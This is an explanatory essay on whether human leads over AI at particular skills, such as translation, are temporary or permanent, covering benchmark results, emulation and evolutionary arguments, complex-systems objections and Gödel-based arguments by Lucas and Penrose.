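# Whether AI can surpass humans at any given skill: barriers, growth curves and the burden of proof

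## What it means for a human lead over machines to be temporary or permanent

Computer programs outperform people at many cognitive tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, but people still outperform programs at others. A human lead is the margin by which a stated group of people outperforms the best machine on a stated measure of a skill. The lead is temporary if machines will eventually erase it and permanent if they never will. Some researchers and commentators expect every human lead to disappear as the technology improves. Others think at least a few will last, perhaps because of a mathematical theorem or because machines learn so much from human examples. This disagreement is about performance at a named skill. Whether a machine understands what it is doing and what happens to the people who used to do the work are separate questions with their own evidence.

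The claim "AI will surpass humans at translation" is incomplete until somebody specifies four things: the tasks, the measure, the people used for comparison (the human reference level), and the resources each side may use, such as time, money, tools and teamwork. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) similarly argues that the meaning of "human-level" depends on the benchmark and the sample of humans behind it. The meaning of "superhuman" varies too. One Useful Thing's essay *Superhuman?* (2024) applies the word to systems that beat most humans, or most experts. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, uses a stricter definition, under which a machine is superhuman at an exam if no person on earth could do better, even after careful preparation. A question about permanence needs the stricter definition, because a machine that beats most experts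 may still be worse than the best one.

### How the verdict on translation changes

In translation, whether humans or machines lead can depend on the language pair. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, evaluates professional human translations alongside machine ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports the 2025 results. For most language pairs, raters marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. From English into Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best machine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 77.6. From Czech into German, Gemini scored 90.7 and the human translation scored 82.8, behind eight machine systems. A single annotator supplied all the Czech–German scores, so the exact gap deserves little weight. The pattern across languages is more reliable, with human translations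 reaching the top group in only six of the fifteen language pairs that included them.

Whether machines lead also depends on which sentences are tested, because a machine can be ahead on average and still behind on a particular kind of sentence. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gathered 3,456 inputs across 109 languages that defeat leading systems. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for a female nurse, while the human translator did not. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the human translation by 88.7 to 84.5 on WMT's 2025 test for the same language pair. Contributors submitted the benchmark's examples because machines failed on them, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that these examples may not resemble typical inputs.

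Whether machines seem to have overtaken humans can also depend on the measure. Automatic scoring programs ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one of the 2025 language pairs. For Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked first by those scores, human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100, against 78.5 for the human translation. (Systems tended to produce standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety.) Measures also disagree about literary translation. When raters marked errors, the leading WMT systems scored higher on fiction than on any other type of text. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which fifteen avid readers compared machine and published human translations of fifteen recent novels into English. Two readers judged each of 386 short passages, and they preferred the human translation in 522 of the 772 comparisons, while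 every automatic metric favoured the machine. After reading whole excerpts of about 8,000 words, the readers again preferred the human translation, by 19 to 11, but that margin is too small to rule out chance.

Those readers also tended to prefer whichever version they believed to be human, though they identified the machine correctly only 17 times in 30. If the measure includes knowing that a person did the work, the human lead is permanent, but it comes from the human label and has nothing to do with skill.

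A coarse measure can produce parity, meaning that the available data show no difference between human and machine performance. In 2018 a team announced that its machine translations of Chinese news into English had reached parity with those of professional translators. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the comparison in *Attaining the Unattainable?*. They left out texts that had themselves been translated into Chinese, and found evidence against parity. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine output better than non-experts did.

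That 2018 announcement also changed the human level used for comparison. In 2016, according to *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), the claim was that machines were approaching "average bilingual human translators". WMT uses professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that the translators' work may not get the editing that a sworn or published translation does. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found marked errors in 19% to 87% of the human passages in the WMT rounds of 2022 to 2024, depending on the language pair. The human version ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of three in 2024. For Japanese into Chinese, it rose from second in 2024 to first in 2025. Harder texts or better translators are a likelier explanation for that rise than worse machines.

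Gemini beat the human translation into Maasai by 9.8 points to 9.6, but both scores are at the bottom of the scale, and Kocmi and colleagues call Gemini's output largely unusable. Some proposals would also set the human reference level far below an expert's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is sensible for general cognitive abilities, but few such adults can translate into Icelandic, so the human lead in Icelandic disappears by that standard.

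The last factor, and the easiest to forget, is the resources people are given. Tom Kocmi told Slator, a translation-industry outlet, that the human translators work under fatigue and time pressure and may not post-edit, which means correcting a machine's draft. A ranking of the 2026 entries by an automated judge, in Kim, Park and Kim's *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), suggests how much that rule could matter. In the two language pairs that had both kinds of human entry, Czech into German and Czech into Vietnamese, post-edited translation came first and translation from scratch came fifteenth. The size of the gap is uncertain because the judge is a language model and, as the paper acknowledges, may simply favor text that stays close to the source. Still, the result makes it harder to say who holds the lead when a person with a machine beats the machine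 alone.

Whether humans lead also depends on the budget. In 2025, a human was the better choice for anyone who wanted the best Icelandic translation, but no human translator could match Gemini on price for large volumes. Gemini's run over the main 2025 test set, roughly a million words across all the language pairs, cost about $251. One person working at a common professional pace of two or three thousand words a day would need well over a year to translate that much.

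A test can fix all four things in advance. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks. At least two attempted each task, with equal limits on computing power and time. They had the same AI coding assistant but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task became the reference level. A win or loss against that level has a definite meaning, although the best of two or three attempts may fall short of what the best person in the world could do.

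### Possible, feasible, on the present path, on schedule

Suppose the skill is now fully specified. A prediction of superhuman performance can still be any of four claims:

1. It is possible in principle: nothing in physics or mathematics rules it out.
2. It is feasible: people could actually build such a machine.
3. Present methods will reach it, given more of the same work.
4. It will arrive by a certain date.

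AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) uses Niagara Falls to illustrate the gap between possibility and feasibility. The exact arrangement of its water over the past ten minutes is physically possible, since it just happened, but people may never be able to reproduce it deliberately. AI Impacts doubts that obstacles such as the need for minute control over particles apply to building a capable machine. That seems right for most skills, because there are many ways to be a good translator, for example, while reproducing the waterfall requires matching every drop. But the claim that these obstacles don't apply is an extra step in the argument, and someone could reject it while granting that superhuman machines are possible.

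Someone can reject a predicted date for superhuman machines and still accept that such machines are possible, that building them is feasible, and that present methods will succeed. Someone who thinks present methods will fail can still accept possibility and feasibility, and even the date, if a new method might arrive in time. Rejecting feasibility rules out both the date and the success of present methods, since no method can produce what nobody can build, but the machines could still be possible in principle. Only denying possibility rules out all the other claims, and proving it would still leave feasibility, method and date open.

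Newman's essay shows that a person can be unsure how far current AI designs will go and still expect machines to match people eventually. In early 2025 he did not know whether the failures he saw, at tasks such as learning on the job or managing a large project, were fundamental to the AI designs of the day or "just the next hill to climb", but he was confident that machines would eventually be able to do anything people can. Much of the argument about AI ignores this distinction between the limits of current designs and the limits of machines in general. Critics who find a flaw in language models conclude that people will keep their lead, and enthusiasts argue that machines will soon match people because brains are physical objects.

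A human lead could also last forever without any technical barrier to closing it. AI Impacts treats the step from "feasible" to "someone will build it" as relatively uncertain, because the builders may not capture the value they create and may face social or legal consequences. People might therefore keep their lead in a skill with few paying customers because nobody builds a machine to surpass them. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports a current human lead in translating medical texts into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Raters judged the human translations significantly better, though the machine translations also scored high. If nobody worked to close that gap, the lead would be permanent in practice, but it would not be evidence of a limit on what machines can do.

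### Ceilings and barriers

A ceiling is the best performance that any agent, human or machine, could reach at a task. A barrier is a reason why machines cannot pass a given level no matter how long people work on the problem, which distinguishes it from a delay, such as a decade of slow progress.

People can already play tic-tac-toe as well as it can be played. With correct play neither side can force a win, and an attentive adult can learn never to lose. No machine can improve on never losing, so the claim that machines can become superhuman at every task, on every measure, is false. But people have no advantage over machines at tic-tac-toe either, because a perfect program and a careful person will always draw. When people have reached the ceiling of a skill, their lead over machines becomes a tie once machines reach it too.

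Even this tie depends on the measure. Two players who never lose can differ in how often they beat a beginner, and a program can play faster and more cheaply than any person. AI Impacts makes the same point about speed and cost for other simple tasks where people already get most of the available value, such as choosing lunch from a menu. It contrasts these with Go, where human play left room for improvement. Newman considers whether managing a research programme could have a ceiling near the human level, since experiments have to run one at a time and the world is hard to predict. He calls the idea coherent but sees no evidence for it. Translation still has room for improvement. For most passages in the 2025 WMT test, at least one system scored 90 or more, but no single system or human translator did so throughout.

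The barriers that people have proposed fall into four kinds, and they do not all threaten the same claim.

| Kind of barrier | What stands in the way | Claim under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | A proof that no computer program can do the task in every case | Possible in principle |
| Computational | A program exists, but it needs more steps than any machine could run | Feasible |
| Method-specific | One way of building machines, such as training only on human text, stops short | Present methods will reach it |
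| Chance-based | The outcome depends partly on events that no available information settles | Possible in principle, but only if people already perform at the limit |

An obstacle can make a human lead permanent only if it lasts and limits machines but not people. Few proposed obstacles meet both conditions. Chance limits human and machine forecasters alike, because even a perfect reasoner would make some errors. Theorems and computational hardness also seem to limit both, unless someone can show that human brains escape them. The limits of a particular method, such as the way language models learn, apply only to machines because people learn differently, but they last only until engineers change the method.

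### One skill or every skill

Showing that one skill is not protected takes different evidence from showing that no skill is. If a machine outperformed the best living translators from Czech into German under agreed conditions, that would settle the question for that skill, but not for Icelandic translation, diplomacy or any other skill. A long run of such results would make the general claim that no skill is protected more plausible but could not prove it, because the remaining skills might be different. One skill in which a lasting barrier, affecting only machines, kept them below the human level would refute the general claim, but the barrier would protect only that skill.

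If the physical nature of the brain shows that machines can in principle match it, that general conclusion covers even skills nobody has tested, but it doesn't show whether present methods are enough or when machines will catch up. If the argument fails, it doesn't follow that any particular skill is beyond machines. No list of machine victories can refute the claim that some skill will always be beyond them, so who bears the burden of proof is a separate question.

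A current human lead is, by itself, weak evidence of whether that lead is temporary or permanent. The ten-point margin in Icelandic translation could look the same in 2025 whether the lead were permanent or going to end in a year. The cause of the margin would be more informative than its size. A shortage of Icelandic training text would suggest a limit specific to one method, or merely a lack of investment. To show that the lead is permanent, one would have to identify something Icelandic translators do that no machine, built by any method, could do as well.

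## The argument that brains show there is no barrier in principle

The main reason to expect that no human lead is permanent comes from the people who hold the leads. An expert translator is a physical system, so at least one arrangement of matter can translate that well, and it would be strange if it were the only one. The research group AI Impacts turned this thought into an argument with explicit steps, and so did the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. Combined and applied to a single skill, the argument runs as follows:

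1. Human brains are physical systems, and they perform the skill.
2. What one physical system can do, an artificial one can do too.
3. Human brains are not at the ceiling for the skill.
4. Machines can have advantages that brains lack.
5. So a machine could in principle outperform every human at the skill, and people could probably build it.

AI Impacts and Chalmers mostly consider machines that surpass people in all areas. But Chalmers also restates his case in terms of specific capacities, such as programming ability, for readers who doubt that "intelligence" is one measurable thing. He warns that growth in one capacity brings growth in another only if the two are correlated, so a machine's success at programming would not guarantee success at diplomacy.

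### What one brain proves

A single brain proves less than people sometimes claim. AI Impacts calls a machine human-level only if it can match any person at virtually any task, and no brain does that. A brain may have room for the knowledge of only one career, in which case a machine that could do every job would need much more storage and might cost more. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example, since humanity can do any task as well as its best member can. It counts only the labor of the person who does a task as the cost, not the upkeep of everyone else.

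For a named skill, the problem mostly disappears. The best translator from Czech into German is one physical system working at the top human level, and a machine that matched her would not also need to perform surgery. But she relies on her body, dictionaries, years of schooling and a lifetime among other speakers as well as her brain. These are all physical too, but a machine may need some substitute for them.

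### Copying a brain

Going from brains to machines requires a separate argument, because physical systems differ in what they can do. Chalmers calls his the emulation argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. An emulation that behaved like a skilled person would have the skill.

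Critics have attacked every part of this argument. J. R. Lucas, who relied on Gödel's theorem, and Roger Penrose argued that minds can do things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some unusual physical process, engineers could build a device that uses it too. John Searle and Ned Block doubted that an emulation would have a mind, but their objection is not about how well it would perform. A dualist could still argue that something nonphysical guides behavior and that no machine can copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he does not consider the matter settled.

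Brain emulation is at an early stage. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes models of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, that reproduce specific behaviors, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain that reproduce known activity in its circuits. But *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes the worm simulation as having only recently begun to work, after years of failure, and then imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviors. The worm has 302 neurons, while a human brain has roughly 100 billion. The slow progress and the difference in scale are good reasons to distrust any predicted date for human brain emulation, but they do not suggest a barrier.

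Even a perfect brain emulation would only match the person it copied. Chalmers points out that beyond a certain level of accuracy, a more accurate emulation is not more intelligent. To show that machines can surpass humans, the argument requires two more premises: that skill above the human level is possible, and that machines have some way to reach it.

### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers has a second argument for the step from brains to machines. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce something comparable, and much faster.

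One objection is that evolution's search may be too large to repeat. Evolution tested an immense number of organisms in the real world over billions of years. Chalmers acknowledges that the process may have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is hard to rule out because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in a trillion.

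The brain exists however lucky its origin was, so this objection casts doubt only on whether matching it is feasible, not on whether it is possible. The objection also applies most strongly to a plan to repeat evolution's whole search. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to translate novels was a by-product. Engineers can select for translation directly and copy a good design as soon as they find it. Gemini achieved high scores translating Czech into German without a rerun of evolution. How much of evolution's search such shortcuts avoid will vary by skill, and we can't work out the amount from the evolutionary argument alone.

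### Why the human level is not a special point

Machines can surpass people only if people have not already reached the limit of what is possible. Chalmers considers three possible barriers: humans might be as intelligent as any system could be, there might be no easy path from systems like us to better ones, or our ability to build intelligent systems might stop at exactly our own level. He finds these ideas implausible but says little about why.

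The brain's origins give a better reason. Natural selection had to limit the brain's energy use, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. AI Impacts notes that artificial systems have no limit on head size and can use more energy. Selection also made trade-offs between skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival and seem general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is bad at chess by the standard of today's programs, and writing one that beats him is no longer especially difficult. Walking feels easy to us but is hard for machines, a contrast that researchers call Moravec's paradox.

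Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the brain is general, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real constraints people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. On the question of human leads, both sides can be right, because a brain that could learn any game in principle may still play most of them badly in the sixty or so years available to it.

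The evolutionary case is stronger for some skills than for others. Our distant ancestors didn't depend on chess or translation to survive, so natural selection didn't push those skills towards a ceiling. It has acted for far longer on walking over rough ground and judging other people's intentions, and people may be closer to the limit there. Even so, the best performers are usually well ahead of the average. The human level could be the ceiling only if the best person alive had already reached the limit. People have reached it in tic-tac-toe, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best translator had too.

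### What faster hardware does and doesn't establish

AI Impacts takes its hardware figures from Joseph Carlsmith's summary of a book by Nick Bostrom. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at up to a few hundred meters per second, while light in an optical link travels at about 300 million, roughly a million times as fast. A computer can also fill a warehouse, doesn't tire after a few hours, and is far easier to edit or copy than a brain.

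The ten-million-fold figure compares one neuron with one processor, but a brain has many neurons working at once. Ragnar Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, puts the number of connections between them at around 100 trillion. If each connection carried a signal 200 times a second, the brain would handle 20 quadrillion signals a second. That is ten million times as many as a two-gigahertz processor could handle at one operation per cycle. This calculation overstates the brain's advantage, because neurons seldom fire at their top rate and modern chips perform many operations per cycle, but it still shows that the raw comparison of speeds establishes little.

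Speed also can't replace a good method. Gemini's translations into Maasai, for example, would be just as unusable if it produced them faster. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, and in 2010 he thought the main bottleneck for AI was software, because researchers had yet to find the right algorithms.

Once a machine matches people at a skill, though, speed and copying matter a great deal. If an exact emulation of an expert translator ran a thousand times faster than she does, it could do a year of her work in about nine hours, or compare hundreds of drafts while she finished one. Given unlimited time, it would translate a sentence no better than she would, but it would be superhuman on any measure with a deadline, and so, probably, would a team of its copies. So the hardware advantages support a machine lead only when combined with the claim that machines can match people.

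### From possible to feasible

AI Impacts argues that something possible might still not be feasible, either because nobody can turn the goal into usable instructions or because nobody can carry the instructions out. Its example of copying Niagara Falls involves both problems, since the goal doesn't specify where each drop goes, and small errors would soon make any copy diverge from the original.

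A translator can succeed in many ways, so translation avoids the problem in the waterfall example. AI Impacts' other example, the hash function, appears only in a footnote but is harder to dismiss. A hash function turns any input, such as a password, into a scrambled string of fixed length. Computing the string is quick, but finding an input that produces a given string can be hopeless in practice. Although many inputs may produce the same string, the search is still hard because those inputs are extremely rare and a near miss looks no different from a random guess.

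Builders can usually improve a machine's skill gradually. A slightly better translation program produces slightly better translations, so its builders can tell when a change helps and keep it. But this depends on feedback, and builders get less of it for a skill such as negotiating a lasting peace, where results take decades to appear and few cases are alike. The comparison with hash functions is stronger for such skills.

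People already create human-level brains by having children, but they have little control over the result. Chalmers remarks that better sex would not make our babies geniuses. AI Impacts still finds the example strongly suggestive, and adds as weaker evidence that existing AI systems already do many human-like tasks at some level. It would be surprising, though not impossible, if doing those tasks better required a completely different method. All this makes feasibility probable for most skills, but the argument for feasibility is less secure than the argument for possibility.

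### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The most detailed case for a permanent barrier is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, by Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher. Both accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that this makes it possible to build a machine with general intelligence like ours. They argue that such a machine would have to emulate the human nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior. In their view, nobody can build such a model because the nervous system is a complex system, and complex systems can't be modeled adequately. They compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine and say that machines will never reach even the general cognitive performance of a crow.

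"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features of complex systems. Among other things, their parts and the parts' functions change, their boundary with the environment keeps shifting, a supply of energy stops them from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that machines can partly emulate such systems, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. But they claim that no model can cover the whole system accurately enough to reproduce human intelligence.

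A newer paper by Landgrebe and Smith (2026), *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rests the case on non-ergodicity. A process is non-ergodic if what happens to one case over time differs from the average over many cases. In an example they borrow from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting sum, a loss of about 5% a round. Over many rounds, almost every player loses nearly everything, even though the average keeps rising.

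They connect this to machine learning through one of its standard assumptions, that the data a system handles in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Human behavior and its surroundings keep changing, so that assumption fails, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later. This is a weakness of systems that stop learning after training. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a system will fail, and people also learn from a past that differs from the future. A system that keeps learning on the job would reduce the problem, which suggests that it is a limit of one method of building machines.

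Landgrebe and Smith also answer the emulation argument in their 2026 paper. They point out that its underlying principle, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, is a conjecture about physics. Even if the principle is true, they argue, a simulation would need the brain's starting state, which involves some 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles that nobody can measure. They add that a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of a system whose future depends on its history.

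Landgrebe and Smith concede more with that last point than they intend. A simulated translator whose life diverged from the original's after a minute would be useless for predicting what the original will do next, but could still translate. Simon makes the same distinction with hurricanes. A model may fail to predict exactly when and where a particular storm will reach land and still behave as hurricanes generally do. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about modeling, nobody can copy a particular mind in full, which would undermine hopes of living on as software. It doesn't follow that nobody can build a different system with the same skill.

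To close that gap, they could argue that intelligence means coping with complex surroundings, such as markets and conversations, and that this requires models nobody can build. Simon replies that people don't have such models either. We cope with hurricanes imperfectly, and computer models are among our best tools for it. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues similarly that self-driving cars need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and that nobody requires a mathematical proof that they will have none.

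Rapaport also objects to Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible". They say they mean it in the mathematical sense, as when Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no such proof. Instead, they argue that each known type of model fails, and cite eminent physicists' opinion that the necessary breakthrough will never come. Rapaport concludes that they have at most shown that nobody yet knows how to model complex systems fully, just as nobody before Newton knew how to model planetary motion fully.

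In their book, Landgrebe and Smith concede that machines can outperform people in settings with fixed rules, such as Go, and they praise AI's "tremendous successes" in "narrow lanes" that include text translation. None of those machines emulates a human nervous system, so emulation can't be the only route to a skill. Landgrebe and Smith still deny that machines can master open-ended conversation and social life. That denial rests entirely on the argument about coping, but human negotiators and conversationalists also get by on partial models.

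The rest of the 2026 paper criticizes the evidence from tests. It cites an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that models had seen some of the answers. Seeing answers beforehand raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. Bad tests make the size of a human lead uncertain, but they can't show that the lead is permanent.

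### Tacit knowledge and the body

Fjelland reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, taken from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Much human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall along a series of small curves, and the right curve depends on the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it wouldn't help. In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother argued that programs built from experts' stated rules would never capture expertise, because the rules experts state are worse than what they do in practice.

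That was a good objection to machines built from hand-written rules, but neural networks learn from examples. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, handles tacit knowledge, since expert players often choose moves by intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape". The computer scientist Peter Denning has revived the objection. According to his publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he holds that machines can use only what people can encode, and that nobody knows how to encode a violinist's know-how. Yet he also expects neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge, which humans will be unable to read. If so, the violinist's inability to explain her skill is no obstacle, provided the machine can learn from her playing or its own practice.

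Fjelland's remaining argument is that computers "are not in the world". They have no body, childhood or culture. He thinks this prevents them from understanding causes, because finding a cause takes intervention. The physician John Snow suspected that a water pump was spreading cholera in London, and the epidemic ended after he sealed it. A program that only looks for correlations can't do this, but machines can also intervene. A robot can push things, and a program can change one condition and observe the result by designing and running computer experiments, which is the skill that TasteVal measures.

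Fjelland also predicted that computers would be unable to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. As evidence he described a chat with Mitsuku, a prize-winning program of the time, which called one of his questions dumb and could not explain why. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Passing for human in a chat is a limited skill, but it is the one Fjelland named, and GPT-4.5 did it without a body or a childhood.

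Four scholars whose work Johnson describes cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, as evidence that intelligence doesn't require motor abilities. But Hawking grew up with a working body and lost the use of it as an adult, which weakens the example. A body may well be the easiest way to learn some things. Software trained only on text could lag behind humans for a long time at skills like repairing an engine or calming a frightened child. That would be a limit on software without a body, though, and engineers can give a machine sensors and limbs.

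Denning answers that a robot without a biological body could never grasp how the violinist feels as she plays. Perhaps it couldn't, but an audience listening from behind a screen could judge only the sound.

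## Theorems about what no machine can do

Mathematicians have proved that there are things no computer program can do. Better engineering can't overturn these proofs, so they are a natural place to look for a permanent human lead. Most arguments based on such proofs rely on two results from the 1930s, one by Alan Turing about computer programs and one by Kurt Gödel about mathematical proof.

### The halting problem

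A program halts if it eventually stops running. It can be very hard to work out whether even a short program will halt. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop if they find one. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that this search never ends.

Turing's result, that no program can answer this question correctly for every program, has a short proof. Suppose someone claims to have written such a program, called A. Given the text of any program, A outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". We can then write a program G that runs A on G's own text and does the opposite of what A predicts:

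```
program G:
    if A(text of G) = "halts":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A outputs "halts", G runs forever. If A outputs "runs forever", G stops. A is wrong either way, so the claim was false. (A program can contain a recipe for reproducing its own text, so G is a valid program.) A more cautious version of A could output "don't know". G would then stop, and A would have avoided an error only by failing to report that G stops.

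The halting theorem shows that no machine can answer correctly for every program, but it doesn't identify any single program that every machine gets wrong. For any given program, either a machine that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" is correct.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a machine can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements.

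His construction resembles program G. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns "this is a proof of that formula" into a claim about numbers that the system can express. He then built a sentence, now called the Gödel sentence, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. If the system proved this sentence, it could also prove that such a proof exists. That amounts to proving the sentence false, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of its Gödel sentence, so the sentence is true.

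Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, follows from the first. The system can reproduce the reasoning above, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then the Gödel sentence is true". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove the Gödel sentence, which the first theorem rules out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading this as proof that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. Another system can always prove a sentence that the first cannot, if only by taking it as an axiom. The theorem also doesn't apply to some parts of mathematics. Alfred Tarski showed that a standard version of Euclidean geometry is complete, and that a mechanical method can settle every statement in it.

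### Lucas and Penrose

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. A machine that produces arithmetical truths by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce its own Gödel sentence. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that for any machine, there is something a mind can do that the machine can't.

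Lucas argues that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because it creates a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Having the machine add Gödel sentences automatically, without end, doesn't help either, because the rule for adding them belongs to a larger system that has its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas wanted to show that minds and machines differ, for which one small failure by the machine would be enough. He did not claim that people are better at mathematics. He accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly all respects, and he called the question it could not answer "niggling". If he was right, people have a permanent but tiny lead.

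The physicist Roger Penrose defended similar arguments in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human mathematical understanding is not computable and suggested that it depends on quantum processes in the brain. The 1994 book contains a new version of the argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers much harder to answer. It goes roughly as follows:

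1. A mathematician supposes that some formal system F captures all her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F".
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true.
4. She reached that conclusion using only F and the supposition that she is F, which is everything F′ contains. Yet F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
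5. This is a contradiction, so F doesn't capture her reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

### Replies to Lucas and Penrose

Turing (1950) answered the basic argument eleven years before Lucas published his version. He agreed that every machine has limits, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. He added that people often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to feel superior when a machine does. Someone who finds a question that one machine can't answer has beaten only that machine, because another may be able to answer it.

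Lucas replied that he was asking whether any single machine could do everything a mind can, not comparing one mind with all machines. That may be a fair answer in a debate about the nature of minds, but it doesn't show that people have a lasting lead at any skill. A normal test has a fixed list of questions, and for any fixed list of Gödel sentences, some machine can mark them all as true. A machine is guaranteed to fail only if the examiner writes the question after studying its design.

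People also do badly at questions designed around them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives an example that the philosopher C. Whiteley proposed in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can see it is true.

The standard objection to Lucas is that he may not be able to know whether the machine is consistent. Gödel's theorem shows only that the Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that as well as a person can. To assert the sentence outright, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. Logicians can be confident of this for simple systems, but a machine that matched a good mathematician might be as complicated as a brain. Chalmers points out that it could be an enormous computation, rather than a list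 of axioms, that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", and no one could tell by inspecting it whether its answers were consistent. Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that a person could be a machine without being able to find out which one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail.

Human consistency is also in doubt. Lucas held that our contradictions are mistakes, which we correct once we notice them, and that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. But having to assume something doesn't make it true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and it was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found an error. Penrose separates correctable slips like this from truths that mathematicians find "unassailable", but it is hard to see how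 anyone in 1885 could have known which category Kempe's result belonged to.

Penrose's 1994 argument needs only one claim of this kind, that the mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound. Chalmers argues that this claim leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine. Consider a sentence S that is true exactly if I don't believe S. If I believed S, I could see that I believed it and hence that it was false, so my beliefs would conflict. If I am certain that my beliefs never conflict, I can conclude that I don't believe S. But that makes S true, so now I do believe it, and my beliefs conflict. Chalmers concludes that Penrose was wrong to blame the contradiction on the assumption that we are machines, and that we may be sound but can't be certain of it.

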